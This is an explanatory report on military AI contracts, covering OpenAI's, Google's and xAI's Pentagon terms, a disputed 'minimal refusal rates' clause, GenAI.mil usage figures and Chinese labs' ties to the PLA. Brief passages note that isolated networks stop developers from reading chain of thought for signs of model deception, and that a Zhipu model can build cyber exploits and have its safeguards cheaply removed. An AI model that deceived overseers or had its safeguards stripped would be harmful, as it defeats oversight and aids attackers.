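OpenAI doesn't expect to end the contract over a violation, but to do so it would have to learn what the Pentagon had done and show that this broke the terms. The Pentagon could answer that its level of human judgment was appropriate in the drone example, or that it hadn't deliberately monitored anyone in the United States in the location example. The evidence would be classified, and the contract terms that OpenAI has published don't name anyone to settle such a dispute.

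Termination would then stop only future use, and could not undo a strike or delete a list of protesters. The Pentagon could take the list to another supplier's model and continue, although replacing a deeply embedded model takes time, as the slow removal of Claude showed. OpenAI's hosting arrangement should make withdrawal easier for it than for Anthropic, which had handed over its model. But under NSPM-11, agencies are to prevent suppliers from disabling systems their personnel depend on, so an abrupt withdrawal could cause a legal fight.

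A company's threat to leave is therefore most useful before a breach, while the Pentagon still wants the model and has no equally good substitute. Anthropic's case has weakened that threat, because a company that ends its contract over a disputed use now knows that the Pentagon may also exclude it from other suppliers' defence work, and that the D.C. Circuit has allowed this once.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

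Refusals trained into the model could also limit misuse, even where no OpenAI employee was present. Whether the Pentagon's version of the model has the usual refusals came into dispute in September, when The Intercept published a contract document labelled "P00003". The document listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defined Mission Models as models that OpenAI designs for national security and that "have minimal refusal rates".

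A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, agreeing to the contents of an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the text with the refusal clause was the signed contract. Within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the actual contract. He thought the document might be a draft but wasn't sure what it was. He promised a full account of the error and later stopped answering questions. Days after the first exchange, the government's lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version".

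OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft that the Pentagon had proposed before OpenAI commented on it. "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it," he said, adding that OpenAI had never agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. The Pentagon's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss referred only to active contracts, but Evans's denial also covers earlier versions.

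The papers don't show who is right. Two drafts can have the same number, so the signatures of 6 February may belong to a P00003 with different wording. However, the government released the text in response to a request that excluded drafts, and its lawyer confirmed it before changing position. The procurement record at HigherGov lists changes to the agreement's dates and value but not to its wording. An unredacted copy of the passage on mission models in the amendment of 27 February would answer the question. In all accounts, the Pentagon asked for the language or at least put it in a draft.

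Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thought that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but OpenAI says it does not supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and a model could have some of that training and still refuse much less often than ChatGPT, as Claude Gov did. The public ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, a refusal that would be useless to a military planner. But the fewer requests the mission models refuse, the more OpenAI's red lines depend on its classifiers and on a few engineers who may have nobody independent to report problems to.

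## Google, xAI and the eight-company agreements of May 2026

Until February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon then signed deals with xAI and OpenAI within a week of each other and with Google in April, and on 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies. It now had a choice of suppliers and, as far as outsiders can tell, had got looser terms from Google than from OpenAI two months earlier.

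### xAI's agreement and the doubts about Grok

A defence official confirmed xAI's deal for classified systems on 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. No other terms of the deal are public.

The deal gave Hegseth an alternative to Claude, but it wasn't clear that Grok could do everything Claude was being used for, so the Pentagon was also hurrying its talks with Google and OpenAI. One source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal", but OpenAI had one four days later.

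Grok's behaviour was a separate worry. NBC News reported that the Pentagon had added xAI late to the July 2025 awards, and Fortune (2025) noted that the "MechaHitler" episode had happened a week before the announcement. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of the AI industry, told NBC that Grok was "probably the least safe of these systems". His comment is weak evidence about the Grok that soldiers use now, because he was describing a 2025 version and a chatbot's behaviour can change with every release.

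Marcus also complained that xAI did not publish the safety reports that other leading labs do. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly told Reason that xAI "has released startlingly little documentation" on its values. This is a more lasting problem than one bad update, because without these documents outsiders can't tell whether a strange answer is a fault or intended. The Pentagon may have asked xAI for such documents privately, but it hasn't said so.

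Elon Musk's position has also changed since Senator Warren first asked whether he was profiting from his time in government. His rocket company, SpaceX, now includes xAI, so the company that launches military satellites also supplies the military with a language model. Musk controls the social network X as well. In December 2025 the Pentagon promised that Grok would give its staff "real‑time global insights from the X platform", according to *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk's xAI To Power Military AI Platform* (Ashraf, 2025). Musk could therefore influence both the posts that reach an analyst and the model that summarises them. There is no public evidence that he has done this to military users, but none of the Pentagon's other model suppliers is in the same position.

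### What Google signed

In mid-April, Google was still seeking contract language that would bar the use of its Gemini models for domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, but allow "all lawful uses" otherwise (Host, 2026, *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings*). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company described it as an amendment to an existing contract. A spokesperson said that contract dated from November, so it may not be the prototype agreement of July 2025.

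Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the text of their agreement. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, which The Decoder summarises in *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The two limits remain in a single sentence, which says Gemini "should not be used" for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

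Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this sentence signals that such uses are unwelcome but has no legal force, so the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, added that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to intervene between identifying a target and firing at it. The words about oversight could also apply to surveillance. On that reading, the sentence doesn't discourage mass surveillance as long as somebody supervises it.

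Google's sentence, as quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), expressly includes target selection among the unwelcome uses. In that respect it covers more than OpenAI's contract, whose weapons clause doesn't apply to a model that only recommends targets. But the broader wording is of little use if the Pentagon is free to ignore it.

Two other provisions give the Pentagon more control. Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, which settles Hegseth's earlier complaint about Anthropic in the Pentagon's favour. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock said that if a technical safeguard stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. OpenAI, by contrast, claims full discretion over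 its safety stack. If Bullock is right about both provisions, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies firmly restrict how it uses Gemini.

Bullock warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its apparent advantages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. That fairly summarizes what has come out, but it compares extracts OpenAI chose to publish with a leak about Google's contract.

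Google says it provides "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. An API lets one program send requests to another. On Google's ordinary service, those requests reach Google's computers, where the company could check them for misuse. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the deal, thinks the phrase is misleading. He guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's isolated network, so a commander's questions never reach the company. His guess fits the separation from commercial systems that he says IL6 requires.

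Turner's second objection concerns the model's own behaviour more than its users'. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it is deceiving them. Google's researchers couldn't do this on an isolated network, and Turner doubts that the military has trained people to do it. Secrecy doesn't prevent the Pentagon from training them, and he hopes it will.

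### The staff protest and the company's answer

On the day Google signed, more than 560 employees sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (The Irish Times, *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, 2026) and warned that AI systems "can centralize power" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), the signatories included more than 18 senior staff, some of them vice presidents, and wanted Google to disclose its defence contracts and set up an ethics board with employee members. About a thousand people had signed by early May.

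Their argument about knowledge is strong. Google's stated test for such work is whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and Turner asks how the company can weigh them without knowing what the work is. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that in February Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. The reviewers in that case had a specific weapon-related product to examine, but an agreement for any lawful purpose doesn't require the Pentagon to show them future ones.

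Turner had tried to close this gap before the deal. His 25-page proposal would have barred the company's AI from selecting and attacking targets without human control over each engagement, and from turning bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. It allowed missile defence and logistics. A neutral auditor agreed on by both sides would check compliance with the weapons rule, and seven senior staff would review contracts and report once a year to all the company's AI employees. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, referred the proposal to policy staff, who by Turner's account had not evaluated it when Google signed. Nobody can check his account of private conversations, as he acknowledges. The proposal itself is public, and it shows that a supplier could have asked for something between a total refusal and a non-binding sentence, though it is unclear whether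 the Pentagon would have accepted an auditor.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. Publicly, the company gave logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats, fleet maintenance and the protection of critical infrastructure as examples of work it supports. It also said it remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The contract isn't limited to the examples Google listed.

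Hassabis gave a better defence in an interview that Turner quotes. He said the world had become more dangerous, nobody could assume democratic values would win, and Google therefore needed to work with governments. Turner replied that someone can accept all of this and still ask why helping a democracy requires giving up enforceable limits.

In 2018 a protest by thousands of employees led Google to drop Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that staff have less influence now because of layoffs and because Google has closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Management never clearly announced the new deal, and a DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about it. Google could also point out that its competitors had already signed.

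The protests affected the Pentagon's view of Google, but not the terms of the deal. In March, several Google researchers, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Some officials then worried that Google might abandon a contract again, according to New York Times reporting that Turner quotes. Turner resigned after the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, also quit, and the title of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, comes from his criticism. Turner knew of nobody else who had left over the deal.

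### The eight companies

The Pentagon announced on 1 May that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services would deploy AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use", and added Oracle a few hours later. It called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies" in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. In fact they do quite different things:

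- SpaceX, OpenAI and Google supply leading closed models: Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Google also runs a cloud.
- Reflection is a start-up, backed by Nvidia, that develops open-weight models.
- Nvidia mainly designs the chips on which models run, though it publishes some open-weight models too.
- Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are chiefly cloud companies, which host other companies' models as well as their own software.

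Emil Michael divided the suppliers into open-source companies, owners of proprietary models and infrastructure companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). He named only Microsoft and Amazon as examples of infrastructure companies. He called "open source" a new effort for the department, probably referring to Reflection and perhaps Nvidia.

Some of the eight already had contracts on 1 May, while others were still finalising the details. The Pentagon gave no prices or starting dates. In July, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking for the contract terms and how he had chosen the companies. Reflection had not publicly released a model by then. The announcement therefore shows which companies were willing to work on classified networks, but not which models were running there.

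### GenAI.mil and its 1.3 million users

Most Pentagon staff never use those networks. They are more likely to use a frontier model on GenAI.mil, which is meant for more than three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. When the portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. The Pentagon had planned to add Grok in early 2026, but Grok and ChatGPT did not arrive until 31 August. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all cleared for IL5, which excludes classified data.

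The Pentagon has adapted these products to government work. It describes ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience" tailored to soldiers' needs and meant for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Someone familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling out travel forms. According to company plans quoted by The Blaze, xAI promised "government-optimized foundation models". Vincent calls the models in general "military-tuned".

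None of these phrases has an exact technical meaning. A company can tune a model by training it further on military documents or by training it to refuse less, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. It can also leave the model unchanged and alter its instructions, its filters or the system that hosts it. The descriptions of ChatGPT Mil and Grok don't make clear which of these their makers did. For Google, Turner cited press reports in February that the company had removed some model-level restrictions for the Pentagon's unclassified work. A "military-tuned" model therefore isn't necessarily more capable than the public version, and it doesn't necessarily lack that version's safety training.

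In its May announcement, the Pentagon claimed that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. It also said that many tasks now took days instead of months, but gave no examples.

These numbers are evidence that access spread fast, but not that people relied on the portal. More than a third of the eligible workforce had tried it while it offered only Gemini. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 99 million, the average user wrote 15 to 76 prompts in five months, or fewer than four a week. The average also doesn't distinguish an officer who uses the portal all day from one who logged in once.

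Some of the use may be due to orders from superiors. One official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. The official wanted to force people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but the usage count then partly measures obedience. Another official said, "I can't build agents", and complained that GenAI.mil had no API access and didn't work inside the official's email. This is hard to reconcile with a count of hundreds of thousands of agents, unless some users have tools that others lack or the Pentagon counts very simple agents.

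User counts also can't show how often the answers were wrong, whether anyone caught the errors, or how the work would have turned out without AI. Warren objected that the Pentagon had offered only the amount of use as evidence of success. A better measure would compare the time and error rate for the same task, such as drafting a supply order, with and without the portal. GenAI.mil holds no classified data, so its figures don't cover the use of models in intelligence or targeting.

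### The known limits, company by company

The table compares the limits on the models supplied for classified work. Anthropic's row describes its terms before the ban. A limit in a contract is not necessarily enforceable, and "not public" doesn't mean a contract has no limit.

| Supplier | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Supplier monitoring | Right to adjust safeguards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
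| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight | None after delivery | Anthropic trains new versions; the Pentagon approves them | Court records |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data; formal signing of this addition unconfirmed | Model may not independently direct weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI says it runs classifiers and uses cleared staff | OpenAI claims full discretion | OpenAI's extracts; Axios |
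| Google | Mass surveillance "should not" occur; probably not binding | Use without appropriate human oversight "should not" occur; probably not binding | Not public | Google must help adjust filters at the government's request | The Decoder; Turner |
| xAI (SpaceX) | All lawful use; any further limit not public | All lawful use; any further limit not public | Not public | Not public | Axios |
| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Lawful operational use; any further limit not public | Lawful operational use; any further limit not public | Not public | Not public | War Department |

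Hosting companies complicate the comparison. If Microsoft or Amazon runs another company's model on a classified network, the host may have its own contract terms, and its staff may have more direct access to the system than the lab's staff. Claude reached the Pentagon this way, through partners that had agreed to Anthropic's policy. The public doesn't know whether the cloud companies accepted any similar obligation in 2026.

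### Whether several suppliers prevent dependence

The Pentagon says its new arrangement "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning it won't be stuck with one supplier. It has good reason to want that, given the slow removal of Claude.

The eight companies supply different things, however, so they can't all replace one another. An analyst who loses access to ChatGPT can't use an Nvidia chip or an Oracle server instead. Three of the eight had well-known frontier models, and those models may all depend on the same chips or the same cloud. Reflection is not fully independent of Nvidia, its backer. The Pentagon relied on Gemini alone on GenAI.mil for more than eight months, while Michael was calling it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". SpaceX adds a competitor in AI but makes the military more dependent on Musk's companies overall.

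Contracts with several labs also don't make it easy to switch between models. Developers will face the same rework as they did with Claude unless they design and test their software for more than one model, which costs money even when they don't need to switch. Michael said that the models have "different attributes depending on the mission". If each unit settles on the model that suits its mission, the Pentagon could come to depend on several models instead of one.

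The labs' bargaining power seems to have fallen as the Pentagon gained suppliers. When OpenAI was negotiating on 27 February, the Pentagon was expelling its main supplier and had only Grok as a replacement. OpenAI obtained some binding language and, days later, more on surveillance. When Google signed two months later, the Pentagon already had OpenAI and xAI, and Google got only a sentence that is probably not binding. Google had initially asked for similar limits, so a lack of interest alone can't explain the difference.

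Besides competition, public attention and the threat of exclusion may explain the difference. OpenAI won its surveillance language after a public outcry, whereas Google's deal got less attention. Google also negotiated after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion, so it had more reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Turner had warned Google's lawyers in March that this threat would affect every later negotiation. Competition and the threat of exclusion reinforce each other, because the Pentagon can more easily punish one supplier when others will take over the work.

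Each company that agrees to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes makes it easier for the next to agree, and makes a lab that refuses look less reasonable. Officials appear to have understood this. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Warren, they hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Michael presented the deals as a "counterstatement" in which the biggest technology companies supported the military "for all lawful use cases". Google defended its own deal by appealing to "industry-standard practices and terms".

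The labs could regain some power by insisting on the same limits. Turner thinks Google might have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in doing this if it had resisted early, but he concedes that xAI would still have supplied its model. One willing supplier is enough to defeat a common limit if its model is good enough for the job, though in February officials weren't sure that xAI's Grok was good enough.

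A lab's leverage therefore depends more on how far its model is ahead of its competitors' than on how many of them have signed agreements. Breaking Defense noted that the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, before the model's public release and despite the Pentagon's ban, because of its reputed cyber warfare abilities. Apparently, no other company on the Pentagon's list had an adequate substitute for that work. Anthropic kept the NSA as a customer after losing almost all of the rest of the department, but no public information shows whether it also kept its limits on the model's use.

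## Chinese AI labs and the People's Liberation Army

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, though refusing had consequences. American officials often argue that a Chinese lab has no such choice, because China's policy of military-civil fusion makes civilian technology available to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the ruling Communist Party. "Military-civil fusion" covers very different arrangements, from ordinary purchases to legal orders, and outsiders can document some of them much better than others.

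In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) trace the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion under its present name in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the policy is mainly meant to get civilian companies to supply the army and compete with the state arms makers. McFaul and colleagues write that the government has used the term less in public in recent years, though its goals seem unchanged.

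### How the army can reach a private lab

The simplest way for the PLA to work with AI companies is to buy from them. PLA units publish tenders, and companies choose whether to bid. Many want even small contracts, because winning one may later give them access to unadvertised contracts with better margins than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies.

Shared research is harder to trace. Seven universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, work closely with the PLA. Civilian universities also work with it. Chin's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public military contracts for AI-related work in 2023 and 2024, including one for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors and weapons.

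In October 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked the Pentagon to add 58 universities and 62 laboratories to a list of foreign institutions that endanger American research, according to UA.News' *US committee chair urges Pentagon to list 120 Chinese institutions*. The universities include Tsinghua, where the AI lab Zhipu began as a research group. His committee counted formal agreements, oversight by defence bodies and other "substantial contacts", which is a vague term. The army can gain knowledge and trained people through a joint laboratory without a contract with any company, but Tsinghua's defence ties don't show whether Zhipu itself works with the army.

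State money gives the government influence over the labs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with Moolenaar's committee, says leading labs can sustain heavy losses because of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A shareholder can vote and can refuse further funding to a lab that needs it. How much influence this gives depends on the size and terms of the stake. Owning shares doesn't by itself entitle a city's investment fund to order a military project, and such funds also invest to attract jobs and earn returns.

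Communist Party committees operate inside Chinese companies. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the committee has a leading role in major decisions. In a private one, its formal task is only to guide the firm in following party policy and the law. Analysts disagree about how much informal power these committees have. A senior executive who also heads the committee may bring the party's wishes into the company, give the company a useful connection to officials, or do both.

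Of these mechanisms, only the National Intelligence Law of 2017 formally compels companies to help. It requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Military intelligence is among the services that may request this help. Anyone who obstructs these services risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

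Legal experts disagree about how far this duty goes. Lawyers hired by the telecoms company Huawei argued in 2018 that Chinese law doesn't let the government order manufacturers to plant back doors in their equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that written limits mean little where the courts answer to the party. Clarke's objection is strong, but the duty is still more useful for some demands than for others. A company can hand over a user's records in an afternoon, but developing a good targeting model takes months of willing work by scarce engineers, and the army would do better to pay them for it.

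### What 2,857 contract notices show

To find out who supplies the PLA, McFaul and colleagues collected notices of contracts it awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They picked out those related to AI with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. They defined AI broadly, including autonomous vehicles, logistics systems and virtual reality as well as language and vision models. They found 2,857 notices and 1,560 winning organisations, then researched the 338 that had won at least two contracts, crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies where possible.

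Of those 338 suppliers, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, which CSET calls nontraditional vendors. They won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did, but their contracts averaged $170,048, compared with $747,340 for state-owned companies. In total, state-owned companies received $242.9 million and nontraditional vendors $100.8 million. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company.

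iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, was the only nontraditional vendor with 20 or more contracts. Its projects included a speech translation system and decision-support software. Other leading private suppliers were PIESAT, which works with satellite data, and the drone maker Chengdu JOUAV. CSET does not include DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba among the leading private suppliers it profiles.

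The study covers only public notices, so it almost certainly misses much of what the PLA buys, and probably the most sensitive part. It also relies on companies' own statements about who owns them, and the researchers believe many of the private firms have hidden or informal ties to the state. The prices the PLA published total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny share of its budget. The data end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, and before PLA units began asking for DeepSeek by name.

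### Tenders that name DeepSeek

Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for an October 2025 report, according to the version TechCentral published as *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). Taiwan News said Reuters found about a dozen 2025 tenders from PLA-affiliated bodies that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Reuters also described a vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

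Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted more procurement documents, "dozens" in six months. The difference may be because Jamestown, a Washington think tank, also looked at police and other public security bodies. Jamestown acknowledged that the number was small for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. In Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET's data team describes one request, for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

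A tender shows that a military unit wanted a product on a certain date and was willing to say so publicly. If it names DeepSeek, the unit evidently thought the model suitable. It doesn't show whether anyone delivered the product, whether the product worked, or whether DeepSeek knew. In November 2024, for example, the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, and Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had fulfilled it (Taipei Times, 2025).

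The award notices that CSET studied are better evidence because they identify a winner and usually a price, but they also don't show that the supplier delivered. Norinco's vehicle exists, but its launch by the manufacturer doesn't show that it has entered military service. Jamestown reports that pilot tests of some DeepSeek-based systems are under way. This is the strongest of these findings, because a system has to be built before it can be tested.

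A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, rather than awards. It found demand for AI on land, at sea, in the air and beyond, including decision-support systems, better sensors and algorithms that combine data from several sources. The Decoder, citing an article the three researchers wrote for Foreign Affairs, also lists deepfake tools and ship tracking. Such requests are good evidence of what the army's planners want, but little evidence that its soldiers already have it.

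### Using a model without its maker

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba publish open-weight models, so a military contractor can adapt one and run it on a sealed network without the lab's agreement or knowledge.

The best-known example involves an American company. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta prohibited military use at the time and said that any PLA use was unauthorised, but it had no way to prevent it. A few days later Meta announced that it was opening Llama to American defence agencies.

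The same caution should apply to Chinese labs. The House Homeland Security Committee describes an autumn 2026 attack on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the intruder used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack shows that the model is useful to a criminal, but it does not make DeepSeek an accomplice. Likewise, a PLA unit's request for a DeepSeek-based planning tool shows only that the model is useful to the army.

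Evidence that a lab works for the army, and not just that the army uses its published models, might include a payment from a military unit to the lab, engineers assigned to a military project, training that the lab itself carried out on military data, or military access to an unpublished model. The distinction also affects what the United States can do. It can try to deprive a lab of chips and customers, which may slow the lab's next model, but it can't recall weights that the PLA has already downloaded.

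The licence for DeepSeek's early models prohibited military use "in any way", but the company released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what users do. Meta's experience suggests that the old clause would hardly have stopped the PLA, but by dropping it DeepSeek gave up its contractual basis for objecting, much as OpenAI did when it deleted its ban on military use a year earlier.

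### The case against DeepSeek

A State Department spokesperson said DeepSeek "has willingly provided, and will likely continue to provide, support" to military and intelligence operations, according to IBTimes UK. That is an allegation of partnership, because "willingly" rules out both the downloading of public weights and help given under legal compulsion. The tenders don't support the allegation, because a contractor could supply everything listed in them without DeepSeek's involvement. The government may have better evidence that it hasn't made public.

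DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about military uses of its AI, according to DroneXL (2025). Its best-documented partner is Huawei. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Huawei engineers have worked at DeepSeek's offices for a long time and use the lab's suggestions in designing chips. Washington has long treated Huawei as a security threat, but the stated purpose of this close relationship is to replace Nvidia's hardware.

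The American government has acted against DeepSeek as a supplier but, as of 19 October 2026, had not put it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of firms that American companies can sell to only with a licence that is hard to get. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

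Congress banned DeepSeek from the Pentagon through the defence act for fiscal year 2026. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security signed an order removing it from civilian agencies' systems, under the same 2018 act that gave Hegseth one of his powers against Anthropic. The department published the order in October. It said it was concerned that sensitive government data could reach China, but didn't set out its evidence. That concern applies whether or not DeepSeek helps the PLA.

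The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies". In December 2025, lawmakers asked Hegseth to add DeepSeek, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Alibaba and others to list of firms* (2026). Press accounts of the June 2026 additions don't mention DeepSeek.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

Zhipu is the only one of the three labs that the Commerce Department has put on the Entity List as a whole company. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department said Zhipu had advanced China's military modernisation through its AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department gave only a brief reason, as it usually does with such listings, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

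In an annex to its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee made a more specific connection, between Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for cyber operations. The report also has a classified annex, which neither Zhipu nor the public can examine.

Zhipu's latest model would certainly interest such a force. The committee says an American lab reported in September 2026 that the model could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. The American lab competes with Zhipu and had a reason to raise alarm, but NIST's assessment is consistent with its report. Neither finding shows that Zhipu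 built the model for the PLA. Anyone can download it, and the committee says that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

### Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

Alibaba is an online retailer and cloud company that develops the Qwen models. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon named it in an update to its list of Chinese military companies, which brought the total to 188. From the end of that month the Pentagon could no longer contract directly with listed companies, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties, according to Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*.

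The Pentagon designated Alibaba a military company on the grounds that it contributes to China's defence industry through its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The published reason doesn't mention a weapon or a military customer. According to Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*, the department applied the same reasoning to the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. It also asserted an affiliation with the commission that supervises state-owned companies.

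Alibaba sued the US Defense Department within weeks. It said it had no relationship with the commission and held no military licence, and that every company in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules. "A regulator is not an affiliate," it wrote, according to AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026). It also said it had given the Pentagon detailed evidence over several months and never received a reply (Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon's blacklist*).

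Alibaba has the stronger argument about the Pentagon's published reason for the listing, which would apply to almost any large Chinese technology company. The ministry is more than an ordinary regulator because it also oversees the Seven Sons universities, but that doesn't show what Alibaba does for them. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation from a White House memo, that Alibaba had given the PLA customer data and technical help with operations against American targets. Alibaba called this false, and the Pentagon's published grounds for the listing don't depend on it.

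Reuters also found Qwen in Chinese military research, according to The Decoder. Alibaba declined to comment on the finding, but maintains in its lawsuit that its products are for retail, logistics and business customers. Both the finding and Alibaba's claim could be true, because anyone can download Qwen, including the PLA.

On 26 October 2026 a federal judge in California stopped the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba. The judge left Alibaba on the Pentagon's list because the court must first examine the evidence behind the Pentagon's decision (Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*). In late November the Commerce Department named one of Alibaba's Singapore units for the Entity List. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department feared the unit would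 divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba denied diverting chips, and the department did not cite work for the military as its concern.

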